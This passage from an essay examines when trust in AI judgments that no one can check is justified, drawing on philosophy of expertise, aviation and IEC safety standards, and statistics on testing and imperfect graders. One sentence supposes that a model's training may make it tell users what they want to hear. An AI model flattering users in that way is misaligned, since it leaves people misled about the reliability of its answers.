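- Expert knowledge. They consider this weak on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic. But they note that climate scientists have to rely on it heavily because they lack the data for full validation.

Durán and Formanek also acknowledge a regress. A simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated, for example, depends on a random number generator, and its results are worthless if the generator is faulty. Trust in a result therefore requires a chain of reliable processes, and they say they cannot answer the question of where the chain ends. For the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, it ends in the kernel, a small program that anyone can inspect and run, whereas for an unverifiable judgment it ends in an assumption that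 reliability on some questions carries over to others.

Computational reliabilism does show that opacity and unverifiability are different problems. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) point out in *Justifiability and AI* that doctors have given patients paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it works. People trust such drugs because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them. But patients can tell whether their pain has gone, so paracetamol is opaque but still verifiable. Babic and colleagues also discuss an algorithm that allocates donated organs, which raises a difficulty closer to the sceptic's. They ask for a moral justification of who gets the organs, as well as reliability. Understanding the algorithm would not be enough, because if it reduced people's chances of getting an organ for driving a red sports car, everyone could understand that rule and still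 object to it.

A further difficulty, the *generality problem*, is that a process's success rate depends on how its task is described. Suppose an AI is right about 95% of medical questions, 85% of questions about kidneys, and 60% of questions about kidneys in patients over 80. Someone asking about an 85-year-old's kidney should use the 60% figure. But narrower classes of questions contain fewer checked cases. For a judgment that no one can check, the most relevant class may contain none, so people have to use the figure for a broader class, and a sceptic will ask what justifies doing so.

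Humphreys also objects that reliability depends on more than how often a system is right, and that a radical error should affect people's assessment of a system however rarely such errors occur. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) defends reliabilism against this objection, but the objection has some force. Suppose a system that looks for skin cancer makes one more mistake in 10,000 images, and the mistake is to diagnose a melanoma in a photograph of a chair. Its error rate barely changes, but doctors now have reason to think that it doesn't detect melanomas the way they supposed, and so to doubt some of its correct answers too.

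### The user and the stakes

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that people should judge the reliability of a system and its user together, because a person has to interpret the system's output before it becomes a belief. They discuss KIARA, a German project to develop rescue robots for emergencies such as a suspected bomb laboratory. When the robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a new user may conclude that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The robot also maps radiation, but for now the map is designed for radiation from solid objects. A police officer who doesn't know this could mistake a contaminated room for a safe one. A test of the robot alone wouldn't show whether a particular officer will form reliable beliefs from the map.

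Schmidt and Blatt add that the rate of true beliefs required for reliability should rise with the ethical stakes. They illustrate this with a well-known example. A man wants to deposit a cheque on Friday, sees a long queue, and goes home because he remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays. If a delay would only mean a small fine, most people would say he knows the bank will be open. If a delay would be disastrous, they may say he doesn't know until he checks. The idea that practical stakes affect what people know is called *pragmatic encroachment*, and philosophers disagree about it.

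People deciding whether to use an AI don't need to settle that dispute. They can follow Jeffrey and estimate the probability that its judgment is correct separately from the stakes, then use the stakes to decide how high that probability must be before they act. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, make a similar distinction in medicine, arguing that a system's reliability can justify a doctor in believing its result but is not enough to justify acting on it.

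Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to assess reliability for users, most of whom can't do it themselves. Developers would describe to the certifiers the system's main parts, the problems they expect, and what they have done about those problems. Schmidt and Blatt take from Alvarado's *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (2024) the view that people need some knowledge of how a system works to know what errors to expect. Certifiers would help a great deal with a radiation map, because they can check it against a radiation meter. They have no such instrument for a judgment without ground truth, and users would still need some way to tell whether the certifiers are right.

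### How a novice can choose between experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments by third parties, signs of bias, and track records.

A novice usually can't judge an expert's arguments directly. But if one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, Goldman thinks this is some sign that the first knows more. He warns that a skilled debater can give the same impression without the knowledge. This evidence is much less useful for judging language models, because they can reply quickly and fluently to almost any objection, whether or not the replies are correct.

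Agreement is useful only if it is at least partly independent. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Let *H* be the claim in dispute. The second opinion multiplies the odds of *H* by

P(second expert agrees | first expert believes *H*, and *H* is true) / P(second expert agrees | first expert believes *H*, and *H* is false).

A blind follower agrees with a guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio for the follower's agreement is 1 and the odds don't change. The same is true of a follower who agrees 80% of the time in both cases. Suppose two experts each endorse a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 30% of the time. Starting from even odds, the first expert's endorsement makes the claim 75% probable. An independent endorsement from the second raises that to 90%, but a blind follower's endorsement leaves it at 75%.

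Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that agreement can have value even when it isn't independent. For example, if followers were good at choosing whom to follow, their choice would be evidence that the person they follow is reliable. But copies of a model haven't chosen to follow anyone. If a hundred copies give the same answer, people learn little more than that the model gives it consistently. Different models may be more independent, but they often learn from much of the same text.

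Third-party assessments, such as degrees and professional licences, are only as good as the assessors' ability to tell who is competent. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, mention Zholia Alemi, who worked as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Goldman cites a critic of the mental health professions who doubts that even qualified practitioners have the expertise their credentials suggest. For AI, the equivalents are certificates and benchmark results, and people should ask what ground truth the assessors had.

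Goldman describes a way to extend trust from experts whose track records people have verified. Those experts can assess others, and people can expect anyone the experts train to have similar skills. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which each AI model helps to assess the next, which relies on a similar idea. But a new model may be dangerous because of how it differs from the old one, and where the two are alike, they may miss the same errors.

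Evidence of bias is easier for a novice to use. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. People have the same reason to be careful with a developer's tests of its own model. The model has no financial interests to disclose, but its training may have made it tell users what they want to hear.

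Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about an expert. In 2001 only an expert could say whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. An expert who keeps getting such questions right must know something that other people don't, and a novice can establish this without learning astronomy. The argument applies very well to AI, as long as the developer doesn't keep replacing the model. But it depends on people eventually seeing the answer. Where they never do, a track record helps only if we assume that skill carries over from other questions.

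Goldman thinks novices can sometimes identify the better expert, but often have little evidence for choosing between them. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about whether novices can reliably reach better-justified judgments when experts disagree.

### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Even when people know an AI is more reliable than they are, they have to decide what to do with their own opinion. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) compares two answers. Under *preemptionism*, people should replace their own reasons with the AI's verdict. Under a *total-evidence view*, they should treat the verdict as a strong reason and weigh it with the others they have.

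The case for replacement comes from track records. Suppose a doctor is right about 80% of yes-or-no diagnoses and an AI about 95%, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 23% of cases, and the AI is right in 19 of every 23 disagreements. A doctor who always follows the AI is right 95% of the time. One who overrules it in half the disagreements, chosen at random, is right only 87.5% of the time, because the doctor's judgment is less accurate than the AI's.

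But doctors can choose when to overrule the AI. In this example, the AI is wrong and the doctor right in 4% of cases. If the doctor can recognise half of these, perhaps because the patient has mentioned something that isn't in the records, and wrongly overrules the AI in another 1% of cases, accuracy rises to 96%. So the better policy depends on whether people can tell when they have information that the AI lacks.

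Lange thinks three familiar objections to preemptionism are stronger for AI than for human experts. Experts sometimes miss things a novice knows, and an AI's impressive record may lead people to assume it has considered everything. People can get stuck trusting a bad authority, and an AI can make this harder to notice if it influences what information they see. People who give up their own reasons may get nothing in return, because many AI systems give verdicts without reasons anyone can follow. Lange also worries that experts who always defer will lose the skill needed to notice when the AI is wrong.

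He therefore proposes that people defer by default to an AI of proven superiority, but withhold or reconsider their deference in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or makes recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly hasn't considered.

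These rules are sensible for an AI that reads scans, but they are much harder to apply to judgments no one can check. If people have never been able to check any answer of the relevant kind, every question of that kind is outside the validated domain, so under the first condition they should never defer. They could avoid this by defining the domain more broadly, as "medicine" or "AI research", but then they face the generality problem again. The condition about disagreement is just as much a problem for kidney allocation, where reasonable people often disagree about who should come first. It can also be difficult to know what an opaque AI has considered.

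The rules also cover when to withhold deference, but not what to do next. A doctor who stops deferring to an AI can order a biopsy or ask a colleague, but a developer who stops deferring to an AI's safety assessment may have to rely on researchers who aren't reliable at the task either. Lange's conditions are a good way to notice when trust is no longer justified, but whether to use the AI anyway depends on how it compares with the fallback.

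### Whether the argument proves too much

The sceptic's argument also applies to people. Nobody learns whether a surgeon was right to refuse a kidney that then went to waste, or whether a transplant committee gave a kidney to the right person. Researchers who judge that a new AI is safe have no record of similar judgments about equally powerful systems. The circularity objection applies too, since nobody can check their memory without relying on memory at some point. If the argument shows that all this trust is unjustified, it gives no reason to prefer people to AI. Refusing to decide doesn't avoid the problem, because the kidney deteriorates during the delay.

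The sceptic can reply that people resemble each other. Goldman discusses the philosopher Richard Foley's view that it is reasonable to trust others without special evidence of their reliability, partly because we trust ourselves and they are similar to us. AI is much less similar to us. Yudkowsky calls its thinking utterly alien, and although language models learn from human writing, writing like a person doesn't require thinking like one. The sceptic's reply is good for ordinary perception and memory. It is weaker for specialised judgments, because I can't assess the safety of a powerful AI, so having a mind like mine doesn't show that someone else can.

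A related reply is that human experts fail in more recognisable ways. Lange observes that people can notice when an expert is incoherent or departs from the standards of a profession, and that AI lacks such clear signs of failure. This difference is real but easy to exaggerate, since a language model can say that it is unsure, and human experts are often confident and wrong. People have long experience of how human experts go wrong, and they could acquire some similar experience with AI.

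The sceptic's best reply is probably that, although much trust in human experts is poorly supported, societies have survived many generations of human decisions that no one could check. This is crude evidence that such decisions aren't usually catastrophic, and there is no comparable history with AI. But the evidence covers people only when they are doing roughly what they have done before. It is little help in predicting how well they would judge an AI more capable than themselves, which is the case that worries Yudkowsky most. In that case, human judgment has hardly more of a track record than the AI.

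### Impossible in principle or unsupported for now

A sceptic can believe that no indirect evidence could ever justify relying on an unverifiable judgment, or only that nobody has good enough evidence yet. The first view is hard to defend for questions that have a right answer, because any observation that a trustworthy system is more likely to produce than an untrustworthy one raises the probability that the system is trustworthy. The increase may be too small to reach a very high threshold, but that depends on the evidence and the stakes, so it can't be a reason to reject all indirect evidence in advance. The first view is more plausible for questions on which people disagree about what would make an answer right, because nobody can say what the system is supposed to be reliable at until they have settled on a standard.

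Yudkowsky is sceptical about present evidence, but he doesn't think any of the problems he lists is impossible to solve. He says scientists could solve them with 100 years and unlimited attempts. He would accept a powerful AI that performed some vital task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thinks current methods don't come close even to that. Lange is also sceptical about present evidence, though much less so. He thinks few current systems meet his conditions, but that narrow medical imaging systems can come close after rigorous clinical trials.

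Yudkowsky is sceptical of the present evidence, but he considers one approach that could change his mind, which is to deliberately produce the problems of powerful AI in weaker systems and study them there. For this to work, he says, researchers would have to foresee which problems will arise, produce them early, and find solutions that still work in the powerful system. They can make progress on all three in the laboratory, but they can't be sure a solution works in the powerful system until they run that system, and by then they are already relying on the solution.

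## Reliability engineering: what standards demand and what testing can show

Safety engineers have dealt with a milder form of this problem for decades. A regulator has to approve a new flight-control computer before anyone can be sure how it will behave in service. Engineers therefore set a maximum failure rate and ask for evidence that the system does not exceed it. Showing that a system meets this requirement has proved much harder than stating it.

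### Stricter limits for worse accidents

The Federal Aviation Administration regulates civil aviation in the United States. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failures by the harm they would do and sets a maximum average probability per flight hour for each class.

| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour (order of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 |
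| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Each step up in severity makes the limit a hundred times stricter. Manufacturers must also show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. The FAA describes the limits as guidelines, and a calculation that meets them isn't necessarily enough for approval.

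The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the one-in-a-billion figure comes from allowing one accident per 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together, and dividing that allowance among about 100 failures that could each kill people. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. Since an aircraft has many critical systems, they don't think the requirement is unreasonable.

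The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes a more general standard, IEC 61508, for electronic systems that protect people from industrial plant and machinery (*Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, part 1, second edition, 2010). It has four safety integrity levels. Each level sets one target range for failures in systems that act only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for systems that work continuously. IEC 61511, a related standard for the process industries, uses the same ranges (IEC, 2003).

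| Safety integrity level | Chance of failing when needed | Chance of a dangerous failure per hour of continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

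*Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems* (Brown, 2000) explains how engineers choose a level. They estimate how often an accident would happen without the safety system and how often they could tolerate it. Suppose a vessel would burst once in 5 years without protection, and people could tolerate a burst once in 10,000 years. The safety system may then fail at most once in 2,000 times it is needed, which puts it in level 3. A worse accident would have a lower tolerable frequency and might need level 4. The IEC advises the process industries to avoid relying on a single level 4 function where they reasonably can, because that performance is difficult to achieve and maintain. It suggests changing the process or adding other layers of protection.

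These tables state claims about systems but not how sure anyone must be that the claims are true. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues) notes that IEC 61508 calls for more evidence at higher levels but gives no guidance on how much evidence would justify a particular confidence. Two engineers could both say that a system meets level 2 when one is 60% sure and the other 99%.

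### How many clean tests a claim needs

Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 uses on average, and each use is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* uses without failing is 0.999ⁿ. This is about 37% for 1,000 uses, so a thousand clean tests are poor evidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. To bring the chance down to 1%, testers need

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.01, or *n* ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.999 ≈ 4,602.9.

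So they need 4,603 uses without a failure. A system that fails more often than once in 1,000 uses would be even less likely to get through them.

Statisticians call this 99% confidence, which strictly means that a bad system would pass the test at most 1% of the time. The probability that this system is good also depends on how likely it was to be good before the test. Bishop and colleagues give the figure as 4,602, one fewer, which is correct if every failure rate from 0 to 1 is treated as equally likely at the start. Other starting assumptions make much more difference. Suppose good systems never fail and bad ones fail once in 1,000 uses. Passing all 4,603 tests then multiplies the odds that the system is good by 100. Someone who started with even odds would now be 99% sure that the system is good, while someone who started at 1% would be about 50% sure.

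Even 99% confidence is weaker than it sounds. Bishop and colleagues work out the worst case for an expert who makes a claim like this and will say nothing more about the system. There is a 1% chance that the claim is false, and in that case the system might fail every time. If it otherwise fails once in 1,000 uses, the chance that it fails on the next use is

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 1.1%,

or 11 times the rate in the claim. To be safe in treating the chance as 1 in 1,000, the expert would need something like 99.95% confidence in a rate of 1 in 2,000. Testing helps a lot here, because a system that always failed would not survive the first test. But if nobody can test the system, nothing rules out the worst case.

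The lower the claimed failure rate, the more tests a system must pass without a failure to support it. The number is roughly 4.6 divided by the claimed rate for 99% confidence, and 3 divided by it for 95%. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reprints an annex to IEC 61508 that applies this to the safety integrity levels. To qualify for level 4 at 99% confidence, a system that acts on demand needs 460,000 uses without a failure. One that works continuously needs 4.6 billion hours without a failure, or about 525,000 years.

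Kalra and Paddock asked in a 2016 RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, how many miles self-driving cars would have to cover to demonstrate their reliability. By the same arithmetic, if human drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles, showing with 95% confidence that the cars do no worse takes roughly 300 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need nearly 14 years to cover that distance. Companies can collect the evidence sooner by putting many more cars on public roads, but the public bears the risk while they collect it.

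### A billion hours without a failure

Littlewood and Strigini ask what people can expect from a system that has run for some time without failing, if they have no other reason to think it reliable. Let λ be its unknown failure rate per hour. The chance that it survives *t*₀ hours of testing is e^(−λ*t*₀). If every value of λ seemed equally likely beforehand, then after a clean test the probability density of λ is *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another *t* hours over all these values gives

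*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

This probability is one half when *t* equals *t*₀, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. It has a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000 hours and about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. To have even odds that a system will run for another billion hours, people would first need to watch it run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

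Littlewood and Strigini admit that it is unrealistic to start with no relevant beliefs, but they show that confidence in very high reliability depends almost entirely on prior belief. Suppose an engineer sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure and concludes that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. The engineer must already have put that chance at 45.8% before the test in one version of the example, and at 49.9% in another. The test has hardly changed the engineer's mind, so the case for the system rests on whatever justified the original belief. They argue that such beliefs need a scientific foundation, and that engineers seldom have one for complex software.

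Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait 10 billion hours on average, or more than a million years, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years, and these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

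Repairing the faults that tests reveal doesn't solve this problem. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military-style command and control system that its developers repaired after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the expected time to the next failure more than tripled, but the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend line to six experimental programs. They generously assumed that the trend would continue, and still estimated that finding just the last fault that needed repair would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

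A repair can also introduce a new fault. Daniels and Tudor therefore say that testers must start counting again after any change to the software, unless they can justify keeping the earlier results. The same applies when a developer replaces an AI model. The old model's 4,603 clean answers are evidence about the new one only if people have reason to think the two behave alike.

Daniels and Tudor also object to treating software failures as random. The formulas assume that the chance of failure is the same on every use, and Daniels and Tudor give examples where it isn't. Suppose a program can't handle 29 February, and someone starts it on 1 March 2016. By the end of 28 February 2020 it has run for 35,040 hours without a failure, and it fails the next day. Bishop and colleagues answer the general objection by agreeing that a program will always fail in the same circumstances. But people don't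 know which circumstances those are or when they will arise, and the probability describes this ignorance. I think this is a good defence of using probabilities, but the leap-year program is still a problem for anyone relying on them. The formulas are valid only if the tests resemble real use in every respect that matters, and people may not know which respects those are. If anything, Daniels and Tudor's examples make the case for testing weaker than Littlewood and Strigini's calculation suggests.

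These calculations depend on the number of decisions, which helps AI, because a system that makes few decisions in normal use may be able to make them very quickly in a test. By Butler and Finelli's formula, if a system receives one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls from over a million years to 16 days. They set this case aside because flight-control software handles at least ten inputs a second, but many AI judgments resemble it. For example, a hospital may want a few dozen opinions a day from a model that can produce thousands in an hour.

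### Someone has to mark the answers

Butler and Finelli add that testers also have to decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about other parts of the test now matter more. One such part is the *test oracle*, the means of deciding whether the system's answer was right. For an emergency shutdown, the oracle may only need to detect whether a valve closed. For an AI that reads scans, it may be a biopsy. An unverifiable judgment has no such oracle, so testers may be able to collect 4,603 answers in an afternoon but have no reliable way to count the failures among them.

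People often use an imperfect oracle instead, such as a panel of experts. Suppose the panel never marks a correct answer wrong but has a 50% chance of missing each error the AI makes. An AI that makes an error in 1 answer out of 500 will then appear to make one in 1,000, so a test in which the panel finds no errors is correspondingly weaker evidence that the AI is reliable.

| Share of errors the panel misses | What 4,603 clean answers show, with 99% confidence | Clean answers needed to show fewer than 1 error in 1,000 |
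|---|---|---|
| None | Fewer than 1 error in 1,000 | 4,603 |
| Half | Fewer than 1 in 500 | 9,209 |
| 90% | Fewer than 1 in 100 | 46,050 |
| All | Nothing | No number is enough |

If testers know what share of errors the panel misses, they can compensate by running more tests. More tests don't help if the panel misses particular kinds of error rather than a random selection. Suppose doctors wrongly believe that a certain symptom is harmless, and the AI has learned the same belief from their textbooks. A panel of doctors will approve every answer that depends on that belief, so the AI could make this mistake in one answer out of 50 and still pass any number of tests.

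The possibility of a shared blind spot limits how confident anyone can become. Suppose there are even odds that an AI is good enough, and a 5% chance that the panel can't see the kind of error it makes. Assume for simplicity that, after enough tests, a sound panel always exposes a bad AI, while a blind panel passes everything. Out of 1,000 such cases, 500 involve a good AI, which passes. Another 25 involve a bad AI that passes because the panel is blind. So 500 out of 525 passes are correct, or about 95%, and further tests with the same panel can't improve on that. If the stakes require 99% confidence, people need a different way of judging the AI's answers. A clean record also raises the chance that the panel is blind from 5% to about 9.5%, because 50 of the 525 passes came from a blind panel.

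Testers can try to measure the share of errors they miss by planting some deliberately. Daniels and Tudor describe a trial in which researchers put 48 errors into the requirements and designs for six functions of automotive software. Human reviewers, an established software tool and a newer tool made by Tudor's company all found the 48. The newer tool also found a real error that nobody had planted and that the human reviewers had missed. People can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, so a high score on planted errors is weak evidence about the rest.

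An overly strict panel also distorts the results. If experts wrongly reject 1% of correct answers, a perfect AI will seem to make about 46 errors in 4,603 answers. Testers could never show that its error rate was below 1 in 1,000 unless they could overturn the experts' mistakes. The oracle's own error rate therefore has to be well below the rate testers want to demonstrate. A biopsy might come close to this standard for some diagnoses, but researchers who judge whether an AI is safe surely don't.

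### Limited confidence or a good process

Other authors have often cited Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper as showing that nobody can claim a failure rate for software lower than 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. In a 2011 article, they deny having set any such limit. How strong a claim people can support, and with what confidence, depends on the system, the evidence they can collect about it and what they know about similar systems. A nuclear shutdown system may have only a few lines of code, while air traffic control depends on enormous networks of software, so it would be absurd to apply one limit to both.

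They still think that for some systems, no one can show in advance that the requirements are met. They say such a system could be deployed only with limited confidence that it meets its safety requirements, or not deployed at all. A less strict requirement might also be acceptable, at least early in the system's life. But they want people to make that choice openly, as a decision about how much risk society will accept, instead of overstating the technical evidence to claim that the system meets the original requirement.

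The protection software for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, as Bishop and colleagues recount. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the reactor also had a simpler, hardware-based protection system. Regulators accepted the weaker claim in the early 1990s, and extensive testing later supported it with high confidence. A second layer of protection can also reduce how reliable an AI needs to be, but only if that layer can detect danger independently, so a colleague who can't tell the AI's good judgments from its bad ones adds little protection.

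The requirement is also easier to meet when the alternative is unreliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. If surgeons fail in 1 operation out of 100, then 459 robot operations without a failure are enough for 99% confidence that the robot fails less often, assuming that someone can recognise a failed operation. Aircraft need such extreme reliability largely because flying is already very safe.

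Aviation regulators have taken another approach to software. The FAA says engineers can test a simple system exhaustively but may be unable to do this for a complex one, because nobody can determine all its possible states. Manufacturers may then use what it calls development assurance. They define what each system has to do, check that these requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. The more harm a failure could do, the more rigorous this work has to be. For software, the FAA accepts an industry document called DO-178. Daniels and Tudor point out that its current version says following the process does not imply any particular failure rate.

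Littlewood and Strigini objected to this in 1993. As they saw it, regulators required a very low failure rate, recognised that nobody could demonstrate it, and accepted an inadequate substitute. Good engineering practice probably makes software safer, but they thought there was little evidence of how much safer. Even a perfect record for a development method is weak support for the next product. Suppose the method has produced *n* systems, all good enough, and every success rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely at the start. The probability that the next system will be good enough is then

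∫*x*ⁿ⁺¹d*x* / ∫*x*ⁿd*x* = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. After 10 successes out of 10, this is 11/12, so there is still about an 8% chance that the next system falls short. It takes 98 successes to get to 99%. The formula also assumes that the new system is like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. By 2011 they thought that little had changed. Nobody was even collecting figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

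Daniels and Tudor defend the DO-178 process by pointing to its results. When they wrote, the standard had been in use for nearly 30 years, and about 27,000 commercial jets were in service. In that time, they say, no passenger jet had been lost because software developed under DO-178 failed to meet its requirements. They also argue that engineers have become much better at proving mathematically that a program meets its specification.

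This is a strong defence of the process as it stands today. If each jet flies 3,000 hours a year, the fleet flies about 81 million hours a year and reaches a billion in about 12 years. Not all of those hours count towards any one program, since different aircraft run different software, but they are far more than any laboratory could supply. The defence is weaker against Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 objection that people would not know whether they had achieved such reliability until after a great deal of use, because that is how people found out. When regulators first accepted the process, they took a risk of unknown size, and it turned out well. They were also approving aircraft that could often survive the failure of any one system.

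AI developers can't rely on that record, because the methods used to train language models have no similar history and keep changing. The record is also limited because Daniels and Tudor leave out accidents in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were wrong. In both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, a sensor failed and the software pushed the aircraft's nose down, as specified. Daniels and Tudor conclude that requirements are now the weakest part of aviation software, and they want engineers to concentrate on getting them right. Engineers can at least agree that an aircraft shouldn't dive into the ground, but the team behind a kidney-placement system has no such agreed requirement to verify, however good its process is.

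## Combining several kinds of indirect evidence

Neither testing nor a careful development process can support the most demanding claims alone, so safety engineers often use both. The case for the protection software at Sizewell B, for example, combined evidence about the quality of the process that produced the software with examination and testing of the finished program. People judging an AI system can also collect several kinds of evidence, such as test results, a track record and comparisons with experts. If each kind leaves some doubt, they need to know how much doubt remains when all of them agree.

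Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, call each line of evidence an *argument leg*, which consists of evidence and assumptions that together support a claim with a certain confidence. One of their examples is the run of 4,603 uses without a failure. It gives 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, but only under the assumptions that the tests are independent of each other and represent real use.

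Let *a* be the doubt that remains when the assumptions are true, and *p* the chance that they are false. If people cautiously treat the claim as false whenever the assumptions are, the total doubt is

*a*(1 − *p*) + *p*.

With *a* and *p* both at 1%, this comes to 1.99%, so a 1% doubt about the assumptions roughly doubles the doubt about the claim. Running twice as many tests without a failure would cut *a* to about 0.01%, but the total would fall only to 1.01%. Further tests cannot bring the total below 1%, because they all depend on the same assumptions.

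A second leg can help if its assumptions might hold when those of the first do not. Suppose each of two legs has a 10% chance that its assumptions are false (*p*) and leaves 10% doubt even when they are true (*a*), so that either leg alone leaves 19% doubt. Let *r* be the chance that both sets of assumptions are false. If two legs with true assumptions leave as much doubt as one, the total doubt is *a*(1 − *r*) + *r*. This is 10.9% when the assumptions are independent (*r* = 1%) and 14.5% when *r* is 5%. When the assumptions always fail together (*r* = 10%), the doubt is 19%, the same as with one leg.

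Legs that work in different ways can give more confidence. A mathematical proof that a program matches its specification leaves no statistical doubt, only doubt about its assumptions, such as whether the specification describes what the engineers need. In one of Bloomfield and Littlewood's examples, a testing leg gives 81% confidence on its own and a proof leg gives 90%. If their assumptions are independent, the two together give 98.1%.

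Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that the assumptions would be independent in practice. If engineers discover that their tests don't represent real use, they have probably misunderstood something about the system, and they may have made a similar mistake in the specification. Even in a large and varied community, people can make the same mistakes. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study of more than a century of measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light. The study found that physicists persistently overestimated the accuracy of their figures, even though many groups checked each other's work.

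### Ten studies that share an assumption

Suppose a safe AI system always gets a favourable result in a study, and an unsafe one gets it a third of the time. Each favourable result then multiplies the odds of safety by 3. If the odds start out even and the studies are independent, ten favourable results raise them to 3¹⁰ to 1, or 59,049 to 1, which leaves about a 0.002% chance that the system is unsafe.

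Suppose all ten studies depend on the graders being able to recognise a dangerous answer, and there is a 5% chance that they can't. If they can't, every study would favour safety even if the system were unsafe. Given that 5% chance, about 25 of every 525 systems that pass (4.8%) would be unsafe, as with the panel of experts that might be unable to see an AI's errors.

| Favourable studies | Doubt if the studies are independent | Doubt if they share the assumption |
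|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 26.8% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 4.8% |
| 20 | 0.00000003% | 4.8% |

After one study, the shared assumption accounts for little of the doubt about safety, because there are many other reasons for doubt. After ten, it accounts for nearly all the doubt that remains. An eleventh study that relies on the same assumption would reduce that doubt too little to be worth the money. But an eleventh study that doesn't rely on it, and also favours safety by 3 to 1, would cut the doubt from 4.8% to 1.6%.

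A second group of studies, with its own assumption and its own 5% chance of being wrong, would help even more. If the two assumptions are independent, the doubt falls to about 0.25%. If the second assumption is false in half the cases where the first is false, the doubt falls only to 2.4%. Anyone judging the strength of a body of evidence should therefore count the assumptions that could fail separately, which may be far fewer than the studies.

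Additional favourable results can increase doubt about a system's safety. Suppose a safe system passes each study 90% of the time and an unsafe one 30% of the time. If the graders can recognise danger, each pass favours safety by 3 to 1. But even a safe system would pass ten such studies in a row only about 35% of the time, whereas graders who can't recognise danger would pass it every time. A perfect record is therefore some evidence that the graders are at fault. The doubt falls to about 7.9% after four or five passes, then rises to 11.6% after ten and 23% after twenty.

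### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007) found the same effect in a more detailed model. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* combines a testing leg with a proof leg to support the claim that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 uses. The testing leg depends on the test oracle, and the proof leg depends on the specification. They assume that a faulty oracle never notices a failure, and that a proof against a wrong specification always succeeds. An expert supplies probabilities for everything nobody can observe, including the chance that the oracle and the specification are both wrong.

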